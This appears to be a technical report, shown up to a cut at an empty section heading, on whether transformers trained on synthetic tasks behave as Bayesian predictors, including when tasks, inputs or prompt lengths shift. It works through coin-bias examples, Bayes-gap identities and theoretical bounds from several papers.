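# Does Bayes-Optimal Behaviour by a Trained Sequence Model Imply Bayesian Inference When the Tasks Change?

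## What it means for a trained model to behave like a Bayesian

A sequence model is a program that takes a sequence of items, such as words or coin tosses, and returns a probability for each item that could come next. Most large sequence models today are transformers, neural networks in which the calculation at each position can draw on other positions in the sequence. The output depends on numbers called the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights over many sequences to raise the probability the model gives to the item that actually came next. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

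In in-context learning, a model adapts its predictions to the examples it receives while its weights stay fixed. The sequence of examples a model receives before it predicts is the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a text that states the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody explicitly trained it to learn from examples.

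Ordinary text is too messy to reveal what kind of learning this is, so researchers study it in small artificial settings. They choose a family of tasks, where a task is the hidden quantity that generates one sequence, such as the bias of a coin or the weights and noise level of a regression (a rule that produces a number from a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise). For each training sequence, they draw a task from a fixed distribution, called the training prior, generate examples from that task, and train the transformer to predict each example from the ones before it. Because they know the training prior, they can often compute the best possible predictions and compare them with the transformer's. The two are often very close. This report examines whether that closeness shows that the model performs Bayesian inference, and whether its predictions still match a Bayesian's when the tasks,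 inputs or prompt lengths differ from those in training.

### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose an experimenter has two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8. For each training sequence, the experimenter picks one of them at random and tosses it repeatedly. The training prior then puts half its weight on a bias of 0.2 and half on 0.8.

Now a new sequence begins with 6 heads in 10 tosses. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each bias by the likelihood, meaning the probability that a coin with this bias would have produced these tosses, and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The likelihoods here are 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴ for the 0.8 coin and 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ for the 0.2 coin, a ratio of 16 to 1. The rescaled probabilities, 16/17 and 1/17, form the posterior. To predict the next toss, one averages the two biases with the posterior as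 weights: 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 13/17, or about 0.76. This average is the posterior predictive distribution, which for any family of tasks has the form

p(next item | prompt) = ∫ p(next item | task, prompt) p(task | prompt) d(task).

A Bayesian predictor starts from a stated prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and averages its predictions over the resulting posterior. A different prior gives a different predictor. For a coin of unknown bias, a uniform prior treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss is then (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so 6 heads in 10 tosses give 7/12, or about 0.58.

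| Tosses so far | Next toss heads, two-point prior | Next toss heads, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 52 heads, 48 tails | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 48 heads, 52 tails | 0.20 | 0.48 |

A predictor is Bayes-optimal for a given distribution of tasks if no other predictor has a lower expected loss on it, so which column of the table is right depends on the distribution. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the item that came next. On sequences from the experimenter's two coins, the two-point predictor is Bayes-optimal. A model's Bayes gap is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. After one head, the predictions from the two priors differ by only about a hundredth, so a prompt that short reveals little about which predictor a model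 matches.

The two-point predictor does badly on a fair coin. Its prediction depends only on the lead of heads over tails, since each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four. On a fair coin this lead is a random walk that keeps returning to zero, so the prediction keeps swinging between values near 0.2 and values near 0.8. After 100 tosses, it has a 92% chance of being below 0.24 or above 0.76. Always predicting 0.5 would do better, by about a third of a bit per toss while the two-point prediction is near 0.2 or 0.8.

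Those predictions are calculated correctly and would be the best available if the bias really were 0.2 or 0.8. But the prior is out of date, and correct inference from an outdated prior can predict worse than no inference at all. So the quality of a model's predictions on new tasks does not by itself show whether the model is still Bayesian. For example, if a model trained on the two coins settled on a prediction of 0.5 for a fair coin, it would be predicting well by departing from its training prior.

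### Where the Bayesian reading came from

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with first interpreting in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In their account, each training document has a latent concept, a hidden variable that governs how its words follow one another. A biography, for instance, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the words so far. At test time, it can do the same with a prompt. If the posterior concentrates on the concept that the prompt's examples share, the posterior predictive distribution gives the right continuation.

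"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves a version of this for documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move at random between unseen states and emit a word from each. Prompts have low probability under the training distribution because they join examples in ways that documents rarely do. A biography, for instance, rarely jumps from "German" straight to another person's name. The theorem states that, despite this mismatch, the most likely prediction becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows, on two main conditions. The prompt's concept must belong to the family of training concepts, and each example must provide more information about the concept than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples.

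The proof assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, so it describes what Bayesian inference would do with a prompt but leaves open whether a trained network does it. Xie and colleagues investigated that question in experiments with 1,000 synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number of examples and the length of each, as the theory predicts, but it did not rise when the prompts came from five new concepts outside the training family. An exact Bayesian with a five-concept prior would be in the same position as the two-point predictor with the fair coin, so the low accuracy is compatible with exact inference as well as with many other explanations.

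I think another of their results is more telling, because models with nearly equal loss on data like their training data behaved quite differently on sequences of another form. On the version with 50 distinct words, a 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer both had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents, and they scored 81% and 85% on prompts, which have that other form. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but scored 96%.

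A month later, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, used in-context learning for an engineering purpose, as a fast substitute for Bayesian calculations that are usually intractable. They train their prior-data fitted networks only on artificial data sets. A program draws a task from a prior, draws a data set from the task, hides some of the outputs, and trains the transformer to predict them from the remaining examples. The loss is lowest when the network's output equals the posterior predictive distribution, so the network learns to produce that distribution directly, without needing to compute an explicit posterior.

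The cleanest check used Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions for which the exact posterior predictive distribution has a formula. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match grew closer with more training data sets. When Müller and colleagues added uncertainty about the settings of the Gaussian process, which removes the exact formula, the network came closer to the ideal loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes TabPFN, a system built on this approach, as the state of the art for small tables of data. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) introduces prior-data fitted networks as transformers that "can perform Bayesian inference". In the Gaussian process tests, Müller and colleagues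 measured agreement on new data sets from the prior used in training.

### Three claims under one phrase

"The transformer performs Bayesian inference" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

The weakest claim is that the model has near-optimal loss in distribution, meaning on prompts generated in the same way as the training prompts. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, provide good evidence for this. They trained a transformer on ten-dimensional regressions in which the first weight was always 3 or −3, a prior similar to the two-coin prior. As examples accumulated, the transformer's errors matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor almost perfectly. The regression weights implied by its predictions were also nearly the same as the Bayesian predictor's. From this and similar tests, they concluded that transformers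 with enough capacity often mimic the Bayesian predictor.

A stronger claim is that the model makes the same predictions as the Bayesian predictor off distribution, on prompts that training would rarely or never have produced. Low loss in distribution does not imply this. For example, a table could list the two-point predictor's answer for each of the eleven possible numbers of heads in ten tosses. It would have a Bayes gap of exactly zero on ten-toss prompts but no answer for eleven tosses. Panwar and colleagues themselves found that transformers trained on varied tasks could generalise to kinds of function absent from training, and that they deviated from the Bayesian predictor when they did so.

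The strongest claim is that the model internally computes a posterior over tasks and uses it to predict. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that near-optimal risk in distribution implies neither that the transformer performs Bayesian inference internally nor that it behaves as the Bayes-optimal predictor out of distribution. They name Panwar and colleagues among those who conclude that the inference is internal. Logically, neither conclusion follows from near-optimal risk, and the eleven-entry table is enough to show this.

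It is less clear what would establish the internal claim. The uniform-prior predictor can use the formula (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which contains no list of possible biases or their probabilities, so it is debatable whether a machine that evaluates the formula computes a posterior. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) discuss the same problem for brains in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*. They argue that any computation counts as probabilistic inference under some set of assumptions about the world, so a definition that allows any assumptions makes every computation Bayesian. Requiring the optimal assumptions does not help either, since statisticians often use wrong models and still reason with probabilities. Aswadi and colleagues also point out that two different posteriors can have the same mean and so give identical point predictions, so matching predictions may not determine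 the posterior.

Perception researchers faced these difficulties long before transformers existed. People often combine what they see with what they expect in nearly ideal proportions. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, called such near-ideal performance a necessary but weak criterion for Bayesian processing, and showed that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian calculation could reach it. As Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, an observer could learn a separate look-up table for each situation by trial and error. Maloney and Mamassian therefore proposed a transfer test, in which the experimenter changes one ingredient, such as the prior or the payoff, keeps the others, and sees whether the observer adjusts at once or has to learn afresh. Maloney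 and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, report that people passed when experimenters changed the rewards in pointing tasks. Later studies found weaker transfer. In Kiryakova and colleagues' experiments, people did not adjust to a new, noisier cue until they were told that the two priors they had learned differed in spread, and even then the adjustment fell well short of ideal. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, measured average transfer of 0.59 and 0.46 in two groups, on a scale where 0 is no transfer and 1 is ideal.

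Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, applied a limited form of this test to small artificial networks. In one case, they trained a network to combine two noisy signals, using only pairs of equal reliability, and then tested it on pairs whose reliabilities differed by up to a factor of five. With just 50 training examples, its error was about 11% above the optimum. Part of their explanation was that the correct answer stays the same under some of these changes, and that the network's architecture happens to favour suitable behaviour outside the training range. Passing the test on one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that a network will pass it on another.

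### What exact inference predicts under each shift

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways that test prompts can differ from a transformer's training prompts. An exact Bayesian that kept its training prior would respond differently to each, and a trained model has to match those responses to behave like one.

In a task shift, the test tasks come from a distribution other than the training prior. The exact predictor receives no signal of the change and keeps using the old prior, so it starts out wrong. Whether it recovers depends on whether the old prior gave any weight to tasks like the new ones. For example, a training prior might cover all biases but be centred on 0.8, as if 8 heads and 2 tails had already been observed. If a fair coin then lands heads in half its tosses, the prediction starts at 0.80, falls to 0.65 after 10 tosses and reaches 0.53 after 100. The two-point predictor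 never recovers, because its prior gives a bias of 0.5 zero probability, which no amount of data can change. A test for Bayesian behaviour under task shift should therefore check whether the model makes the same error as the old-prior predictor at each prompt length. Liu and colleagues ran such a test by changing the noise level of the tasks, and concluded that their transformer did not necessarily perform Bayesian inference.

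In most of the perception experiments, the observer can see that the cue has become noisier or knows that the payoffs have changed. But a transformer can learn of a new prior only through the examples in the prompt, and a single prompt contains a single task, so an exact Bayesian would also fail to adopt the new prior.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs and leaves the relation of output to input alone. Here exact inference has nothing to unlearn. Write w for the task and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the examples. The posterior is proportional to p(w) multiplied by p(xᵢ) p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) for every example. If the inputs are independent of the task, p(xᵢ) does not contain w, and it cancels when the posterior is rescaled. For linear tasks with Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance τ² on each weight, the Bayesian predictor is ridge regression, which is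 least squares with a penalty on large weights:

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The inputs appear in the formula and their distribution does not. The same formula stays Bayes-optimal for any new input distribution, although the loss itself may go up, since larger inputs magnify whatever uncertainty remains about the weights. The cancellation does need the independence. In Xie and colleagues' documents the inputs are themselves text that the concept generated, so they carry information about the task, and a change in their distribution would matter to the posterior.

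Under prompt length shift, the test prompts hold more or fewer examples than the training prompts did. Bayes' rule adds one factor to the likelihood for each example, so the rule is again unchanged and optimal, with a posterior that usually narrows as the prompt grows. A transformer, however, is not guaranteed to stay optimal. Many transformers receive positional encodings, numbers that mark where in the sequence each item stands, and a longer prompt uses encodings that did not appear in training. Müller and colleagues left positional encodings out, which makes the prediction independent of the order of the examples, as it should be when they are independent draws from one task. They also trained the network on prompts of many lengths.

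## What training theory guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

Bayes' rule determines how an exact Bayesian responds to each shift, but a trained transformer must respond the same way only if its training forces it to. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the claim that transformers learn the Bayesian predictor as a common assumption. The assumption requires an arbitrarily powerful model, training that reaches the optimum, and negligible error from training on a finite number of sequences. Several groups have replaced parts of this assumption with theorems. Most of these theorems cover prompts drawn from the training distribution, and extending them to other prompts requires a further argument about how often such prompts occurred in training.

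### Why the Bayesian predictor minimises the training loss

Let B(y | x) be the probability that the Bayesian predictor gives to the next item y after a prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the probability that some other predictor gives it. Many different tasks can generate a training sequence that begins with x. Across all of those sequences, the next item follows the posterior predictive distribution, B(· | x). The expected log loss of Q after this prompt is therefore

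−Σ B(y | x) log Q(y | x) = −Σ B(y | x) log B(y | x) + Σ B(y | x) log [B(y | x) / Q(y | x)],

where each sum runs over the possible next items. On the right, −Σ B log B is the Bayesian predictor's own expected loss. The sum that follows it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(B ‖ Q), a measure of how far Q is from B. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Averaging over training prompts gives

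expected loss of Q = expected loss of B + average of D(B ‖ Q) over training prompts.

The average divergence is the Bayes gap. It is zero only if Q equals B on every prompt with positive probability in training, so on those prompts the Bayesian predictor is the unique minimiser of the loss.

The expected loss weights the error on each prompt by how often that prompt occurs in training. Suppose a predictor agrees with the two-point predictor for the 0.2 and 0.8 coins everywhere except after 6 heads in 10 tosses, where it gives heads a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.76. The divergence after that prompt is about 0.10 bits. But only 4.7% of ten-toss training prompts contain 6 heads, so the error raises the expected loss on the eleventh toss by only 0.005 bits. The same error on a rarer prompt would raise the loss by less.

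Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use this identity to measure in bits how close small transformers come to the Bayesian predictor. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with a uniform prior over the bias. They tested both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For the two exact Bayesian predictors, the difference was 2.290 bits. In distribution, the first model therefore gained almost exactly as much from its prior as an exact Bayesian predictor would.

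### The same split for squared error

Regression models usually return a single number, and researchers train them on squared error. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, build their theory on the corresponding identity. Let f be the true output without noise, M the model's prediction, and M* the posterior mean, which is the best prediction under squared error. Write f − M as (f − M*) + (M* − M) and square it. For a fixed prompt, M* − M is a fixed number and f − M* averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes:

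E[(f − M)²] = E[(M − M*)²] + E[Var(f | prompt)].

Here E[(M − M*)²] is the Bayes gap. The remaining term is the posterior variance, the uncertainty about the task left after the prompt. It does not depend on the model, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it. A Bayes gap of zero guarantees less here than under log loss, because it fixes only the mean of the predictive distribution.

Wakayama and Suzuki then bound the Bayes gap of a trained network. Suppose training uses N prompts of p examples each, and the network summarises each prompt with m learned features. Let d be the number of inputs plus one, and let α, between 0 and 1, describe how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes as the examples move. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected gap is at most

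m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

The term m^(−2α/d) is the error from approximating the Bayesian predictor with only m features. Adding features reduces this error but increases the estimation error, m/(pN). The 1/N term does not depend on p because each prompt comes from only one task, so longer prompts cannot fully replace more tasks. With the best choice of m, the terms that contain m shrink as (pN)^(−2α/(d+2α)). For eight inputs and α = 1, the exponent is −2/11, so halving this part of the bound takes about 45 times as much data.

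The proof assumes bounded inputs and task functions, and it covers a simplified transformer with uniform attention, which averages the features of all examples with equal weight. To test whether ordinary transformers behave similarly, Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear regressions. A formula with the same form as the bound explained 91% of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas that used only N or only p explained 3% and 2%. They take this as support for the general trend, not the exact exponents. The theorem bounds the average distance between two sets of predictions on prompts like those used in training, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title.

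They also prove that when the training tasks come from several families, the Bayesian predictor's error from not knowing the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example on average favours the true family over the others. A network shares this behaviour to the extent that its Bayes gap is small.

### A bound for ordinary transformers

Liu and colleagues prove a bound for multilayer transformers with ordinary attention, but they compare the trained network with a weaker standard than the Bayesian predictor. Let n be the number of training sequences, each generated by its own task, and T the number of examples in each sequence. Let S be the context window, the number of earlier examples that the transformer can use for a prediction. With high probability,

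risk of the trained transformer − risk of the best transformer ≤ Õ(√(min{S, T}/(nT))).

Risk means expected loss on the training distribution. The best transformer is the one with the lowest risk among all networks of the same architecture with bounded weights. Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors.

The window matters because neighbouring predictions in a sequence draw on overlapping examples, so they are not independent evidence. Predictions S steps apart no longer overlap, so a long sequence counts as roughly T/S independent pieces. For example, with 10,000 sequences of 1,000 examples and a window of 50, the square root is about 0.002. If the window covers the whole sequence, it becomes √(1/n), or 0.01.

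Two further errors separate the best transformer from the Bayesian predictor. The architecture may be unable to represent the best rule that uses only the last S examples, and that rule may itself be worse than the Bayesian predictor, which uses the whole prompt. Liu and colleagues show that in a linear regression example, discarding older examples causes a loss of at least order 1/S on long prompts. Increasing S reduces this loss but loosens the bound.

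Feder and Urbanke's measurements show that architecture can matter a great deal. In one of their artificial languages, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values, and the code changes from sequence to sequence. Training a two-layer transformer four times as much lowered the gap after 1,024 symbols only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. Doubling the training of an eight-layer transformer lowered it from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. The small network seems to have been limited by what it could represent or learn to represent, and the large one by the amount of training.

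Liu and colleagues also assume that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training data, as do Wakayama and Suzuki. Gradient-based training does not guarantee this, so in practice one has to measure the Bayes gap.

### From training prompts to shifted prompts

Suppose a measurement shows that the Bayes gap is small. To see what this implies for shifted prompts, let P(x) be the probability of a prompt x in training, P′(x) its probability in the test, and D(x) the divergence of the model from the Bayesian predictor after that prompt. The Bayesian predictor here keeps its training prior. The average divergence on test prompts is

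Σ P′(x) D(x) = Σ [P′(x)/P(x)] P(x) D(x) ≤ κ × Bayes gap,

where κ is the largest value of P′(x)/P(x). The bound is exact when all of the disagreement falls on the prompts with the largest ratio. It limits the model's distance from the old-prior predictor, which may itself predict the new tasks badly.

If the Bayes gap is exactly zero, the size of κ does not matter. The model must agree with the Bayesian predictor on every prompt that training could have produced, however rarely. A transformer with a gap of zero on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins would therefore match the two-point predictor on a fair coin, even as that predictor's estimates swing between 0.2 and 0.8. A bias of 0.5 has zero prior probability, but either training coin can produce any finite sequence of heads and tails, so training covers every prompt the fair coin can produce.

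Trained networks have small but nonzero gaps, so the ratio matters a great deal. For a fair coin, the ratio is largest when a prompt has as many heads as tails. For such prompts, it equals 1.25 to the power of the number of tosses after training on the two coins, but grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of tosses after training on a uniform prior.

| Tosses in the prompt | Largest ratio after two-point training | Largest ratio after uniform training |
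|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 70,000 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 4.9 billion | 8.0 |

With the uniform prior, a small in-distribution gap guarantees close agreement on a fair coin even after 100 tosses. With the two-point prior, the guarantee is useful for ten tosses but not for 100.

A calculation shows how an error could escape notice. The probability of getting between 45 and 55 heads in 100 tosses is about 73% for a fair coin, but about 1.4 in 100 million under the two-point prior. If a model diverged from the Bayesian predictor by one bit after every sequence with 45 to 55 heads, and matched it exactly after all others, its Bayes gap on the 101st toss would be 0.000000014 bits, which is too small to measure. Its average divergence on a fair coin would be 0.73 bits.

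Feder and Urbanke trained their two-point model on 1.28 million sequences. The chance that even one of these had between 45 and 55 heads in its first 100 tosses is about 2%. The model matched the Bayesian predictor in tests on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, but these tests don't establish how it behaves on a fair coin. It might still match there, because a network that learned from short prompts to track the difference between the numbers of heads and tails could do the same on long ones. That match would come from how the network extrapolates, since the training loss hardly constrains it on long, nearly balanced prompts.

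If a prompt has zero probability in training, the training loss doesn't constrain the model's prediction for it, so two models with the same loss can give opposite answers. For instance, Feder and Urbanke's coin sequences contained 257 tosses, so the loss doesn't measure whether the network still follows Bayes' rule at 300. A limit on how sharply predictions can change may partly make up for prompts missing from training, and Wakayama and Suzuki prove a result of this kind for changes in the inputs.

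The ratio is easier to bound when the test tasks come from within the training prior. If no task is more than K times as probable in the test as in training, then no prompt of any length is either, because a prompt's probability is an average over tasks. For example, if training draws biases uniformly between 0 and 1 and the test draws them uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6, K is 5.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, turn the ratio into a bound on accuracy. They compare a trained transformer with a predictor that knows the task. Under their conditions, the transformer's average extra loss per example is at most of order

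β/T + κΔ.

Here T is the number of examples in the prompt, and Δ bounds the network's average distance from the Bayesian predictor on training prompts. The quantity β is an upper bound on log(1/prior probability of the true task), so β/T reflects the extra loss from having to work out which task generated the prompt. As an example of missing coverage, Zhang and colleagues describe a model that would struggle to calculate 2 × 3 from a prompt because its training text contains no numbers or mathematical symbols. For a fair coin after two-point training, β is infinite, so the theorem rightly gives no limit on the extra loss.

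### Model averaging and the objection to it

Zhang and colleagues also claim that a perfectly pretrained language model reaches its predictions by Bayesian model averaging, in which it first computes a posterior over tasks and then averages the tasks' predictions with the posterior as weights. By "perfectly pretrained" they mean that the model returns the true probability of the next item after every prompt. They complete the proof by using the laws of probability to rewrite that probability as an average over tasks with posterior weights.

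The proof shows that two expressions are equal, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it holds for any network structure. For the same reason, it cannot show that a particular network carries out the averaging. For example, if a coin's bias has a uniform prior, a network that only evaluates (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) also satisfies the proposition.

Zhang and colleagues make a separate argument about structure. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer draw on earlier positions, returns a weighted sum of stored values, with larger weights for positions that resemble the current one. For regression tasks with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior mean is also a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with the weights normalised differently. They prove that, under certain conditions, ordinary attention approaches this Bayesian version, up to a constant factor, as the number of examples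 goes to infinity. This makes it more plausible that attention could support Bayesian regression. But with that many examples the prior normally has little influence, so the result does not show that attention applies the right prior to a short prompt.

Liu and colleagues argue that others, including Zhang and colleagues, wrongly infer structure from loss. They also report an experiment in which performance in distribution did not determine performance under shift. In training, the noise level of a regression depended on the sign of its weights. It lay between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.5 and 0.7 when the weights were positive, and between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.7 and 0.9 when they were negative. The shifted tasks swapped the ranges for positive and negative weights. Liu and colleagues measured how often the transformer's noise estimates late in the prompt fell in the correct ranges.

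In-distribution accuracy levelled off after 20,000 training steps. Accuracy on the swapped tasks rose to 80% over the same period but later declined steadily. So networks from different stages of training could be equally accurate in distribution but behave differently under shift.

The decline does not show that the network was becoming less Bayesian. An exact Bayesian with the training prior gives the swapped pairings zero probability, so it would nearly always choose a noise level from the wrong ranges. Liu and colleagues found that most of the network's errors followed the training pairing, and they attribute the decline to growing confidence in the training prior. Longer training may therefore have brought the network closer to the exact Bayesian with that prior. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, and the Bayes gap may still have been shrinking after accuracy levelled off.

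The objection holds for internal structure even when a network's gap is zero. It also holds for behaviour under shift at the small gaps real networks have, but its strength there depends on how well training covers the test prompts. A gap of zero would determine the model's predictions on every prompt that training covers, and a small gap can nearly determine them on prompts that are not much more likely at test time than in training.

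### A proof of robustness within the training prior

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that a transformer can remain accurate under some task shifts. The training tasks are random functions of varying smoothness, and smoother functions are easier to learn. At test time, the tasks all have one smoothness, which the transformer has to work out from the prompt. They may also come from a shifted distribution.

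Their argument splits the transformer's error on the test tasks into its distance from the old-prior Bayesian predictor and that predictor's own distance from the truth:

test error ≤ 4R √[(χ² + 1) × Bayes gap] + 2 × (test error of the old-prior Bayesian predictor).

Test error is the average squared distance from the true function, and R bounds the size of the functions. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures the shift between training and test. To calculate χ² + 1, one divides each task's probability in the test by its probability in training, squares the ratio, and averages over the training prior. If coin biases are uniform between 0 and 1 in training and uniform between 0.4 and 0.6 in the test, the ratio is 5 for a fifth of the training tasks and 0 for the rest, so χ² + 1 is 5.

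The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which allows some tasks to have very large ratios as long as the average of the squares is finite, but the resulting bound can be loose. With R = 1 and χ² + 1 = 5, a Bayes gap of 0.0001 allows the square-root term to reach 0.09, about 900 times the gap. The guarantee is therefore useful only if training makes the gap very small. Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with enough training data can make it as small as desired.

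The remaining error comes from the old-prior predictor, whose prior gives some weight to every smoothness level in training. Ma and colleagues prove that this predictor learns any function in the support of its prior at the best possible rate. For functions of d inputs with smoothness β, the transformer's test error after k examples is at most a constant times k^(−2β/(2β+d)). With one input, this bound falls as k^(−2/3) when β is 1 and as k^(−4/5) when β is 2. The same constant applies to all test distributions up to a chosen value of χ². A companion theorem shows that, for shifts with a bounded probability ratio, even a method that knows the test distribution cannot learn at a faster rate.

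They also trained a 24-layer transformer and tested it on functions of four levels of smoothness. Its error was lower for smoother functions and changed little when the distribution shifted.

For any prompt length and largest shift chosen in advance, the theorem guarantees that some network size and amount of training data are sufficient, but it does not give numbers for the size or amount. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed transformer may still need further training if it is too small, its training data were insufficient, the shift is large, or the test tasks lie outside the support of the training prior. The fair coin lies outside that support after two-point training, so χ² is infinite.

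The theorem therefore answers part of Liu and colleagues' objection. For shifts within the support of the training prior, a sufficiently low training loss guarantees good predictions on the shifted tasks. The theorem does not address how the network computes those predictions.

### When agreement carries over

A transformer's agreement with the Bayesian predictor is guaranteed to carry over from training prompts to shifted prompts when the following conditions hold:

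- **The comparison uses the right prior.** It has to be the distribution of tasks that training actually used, which for a finite task pool means the pool itself.
- **The Bayes gap is small.** This requires an architecture that can represent the Bayesian predictor closely, enough training data, and an optimiser that finds suitable weights.
- **Training covers the test prompts.** Their inputs, outputs and lengths must all be ones that training could have produced, unless a separate argument, such as one from smoothness, extends the result to other prompts.
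- **The gap is small relative to the shift.** The product of the gap and the largest ratio of test to training probability must still be small, or else the corresponding bound with χ² must be.

In general, the predictions will also be accurate on the new tasks only if the training prior gives weight to those tasks or to tasks arbitrarily close to them.

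## An experiment that changes the noise level of the tasks

Liu and colleagues base their case against the Bayesian reading mainly on an experiment that changed the noise level of regression tasks (they also tried new inputs and new prompt lengths). Their transformers came close to the Bayesian predictor on tasks from the training prior, but differed clearly from it on much noisier tasks. The implications for Bayesian inference depend on which prior one attributes to the transformers. The Bayesian predictor used a continuous prior, whereas the transformers were trained on a finite pool of tasks drawn once from that prior.

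### Why the model also predicts its uncertainty

Each task in the experiment consists of eight weights, w, and a noise level, σ. An output is the weighted sum of eight inputs plus random noise with standard deviation σ. After each prompt, the transformer returns a prediction ŷ of the next output and a number s, the typical size of the error in that prediction. The loss is

log s + (y − ŷ)²/(2s²),

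where y is the true output. A value of s that is too large raises the first term, and one that is too small magnifies the squared error. If the expected squared error of ŷ is v, the loss is lowest when s² = v, so training favours an accurate statement of uncertainty. The best s² is the sum of the expected noise variance and the variance that comes from not yet knowing the weights.

Predictions of the output alone would reveal little in this experiment. The penalty in ridge regression is the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance of the weights. Liu and colleagues gave each weight a prior mean of 1 and a prior variance of σ², so noisier tasks also have more widely spread weights and the ratio is always 1. The Bayesian estimate of the weights is

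ŵ = (XᵀX + I)⁻¹(Xᵀy + **1**),

where X holds the inputs, y the outputs, and **1** is a vector of eight ones. The noise level does not appear. A network that had learned only this formula would make the best possible predictions of the output at every noise level without ever estimating the noise.

In other set-ups the right penalty depends on the noise, but this matters mostly for short prompts. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer that predicts only the output, and finds that the effect of a noise shift disappears as the prompt grows.

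The uncertainty is more informative. With eight examples or fewer, least squares can normally fit every output exactly, so there are no residual errors to estimate the noise from. A good value of s must then come from knowledge of the training tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that this distinguishes a predictor that uses a prior from any method that uses only the prompt. As the prompt grows, the noise level can be estimated from the residuals and the prior matters less. After a shift in the noise, an exact Bayesian should therefore start with an error of a known size, which should shrink at a known rate as examples are added.

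### The Bayesian predictor for an unknown noise level

The training prior on 1/σ² is a gamma distribution with shape 20 and rate 20. About 95% of the noise levels drawn from it lie between 0.82 and 1.28. This choice gives the posterior a simple form. After n examples, the distribution of 1/σ² is again a gamma distribution, now with shape 20 + n/2 and rate 20 + Q/2. Here Q is a sum of squares that measures how far the outputs are from those expected with all weights equal to 1, after an allowance for the spread of the weights. For a new input x, the Bayesian predictor gives

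s² = (20 + Q/2)/(19 + n/2) × (1 + xᵀ(XᵀX + I)⁻¹x).

The fraction is the estimate of the noise variance. The factor in brackets accounts for uncertainty about the weights and approaches 1 as examples accumulate. The prior has the same effect on the noise estimate as 40 earlier observations with a noise level of 1, so a few surprising outputs can't change the estimate much.

Liu and colleagues trained one transformer on a pool of 4,096 tasks and another on a pool of 65,536. Each trained on 200,000 batches of 64 sequences, or 12.8 million sequences. A task from the small pool therefore appeared about 3,125 times and one from the large pool about 195 times, with new inputs and noise each time. Liu and colleagues drew new tasks for testing from the continuous prior rather than from the pools.

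On these fresh tasks, both transformers had squared errors and average uncertainty close to the Bayesian predictor's. Two predictors can have the same average uncertainty and still disagree on individual prompts, so Liu and colleagues also measured the difference in s prompt by prompt. The transformers' values were again close to the Bayesian ones, and those of the model with the larger pool were closer.

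### Noise levels of about 0.5, 2 and 4

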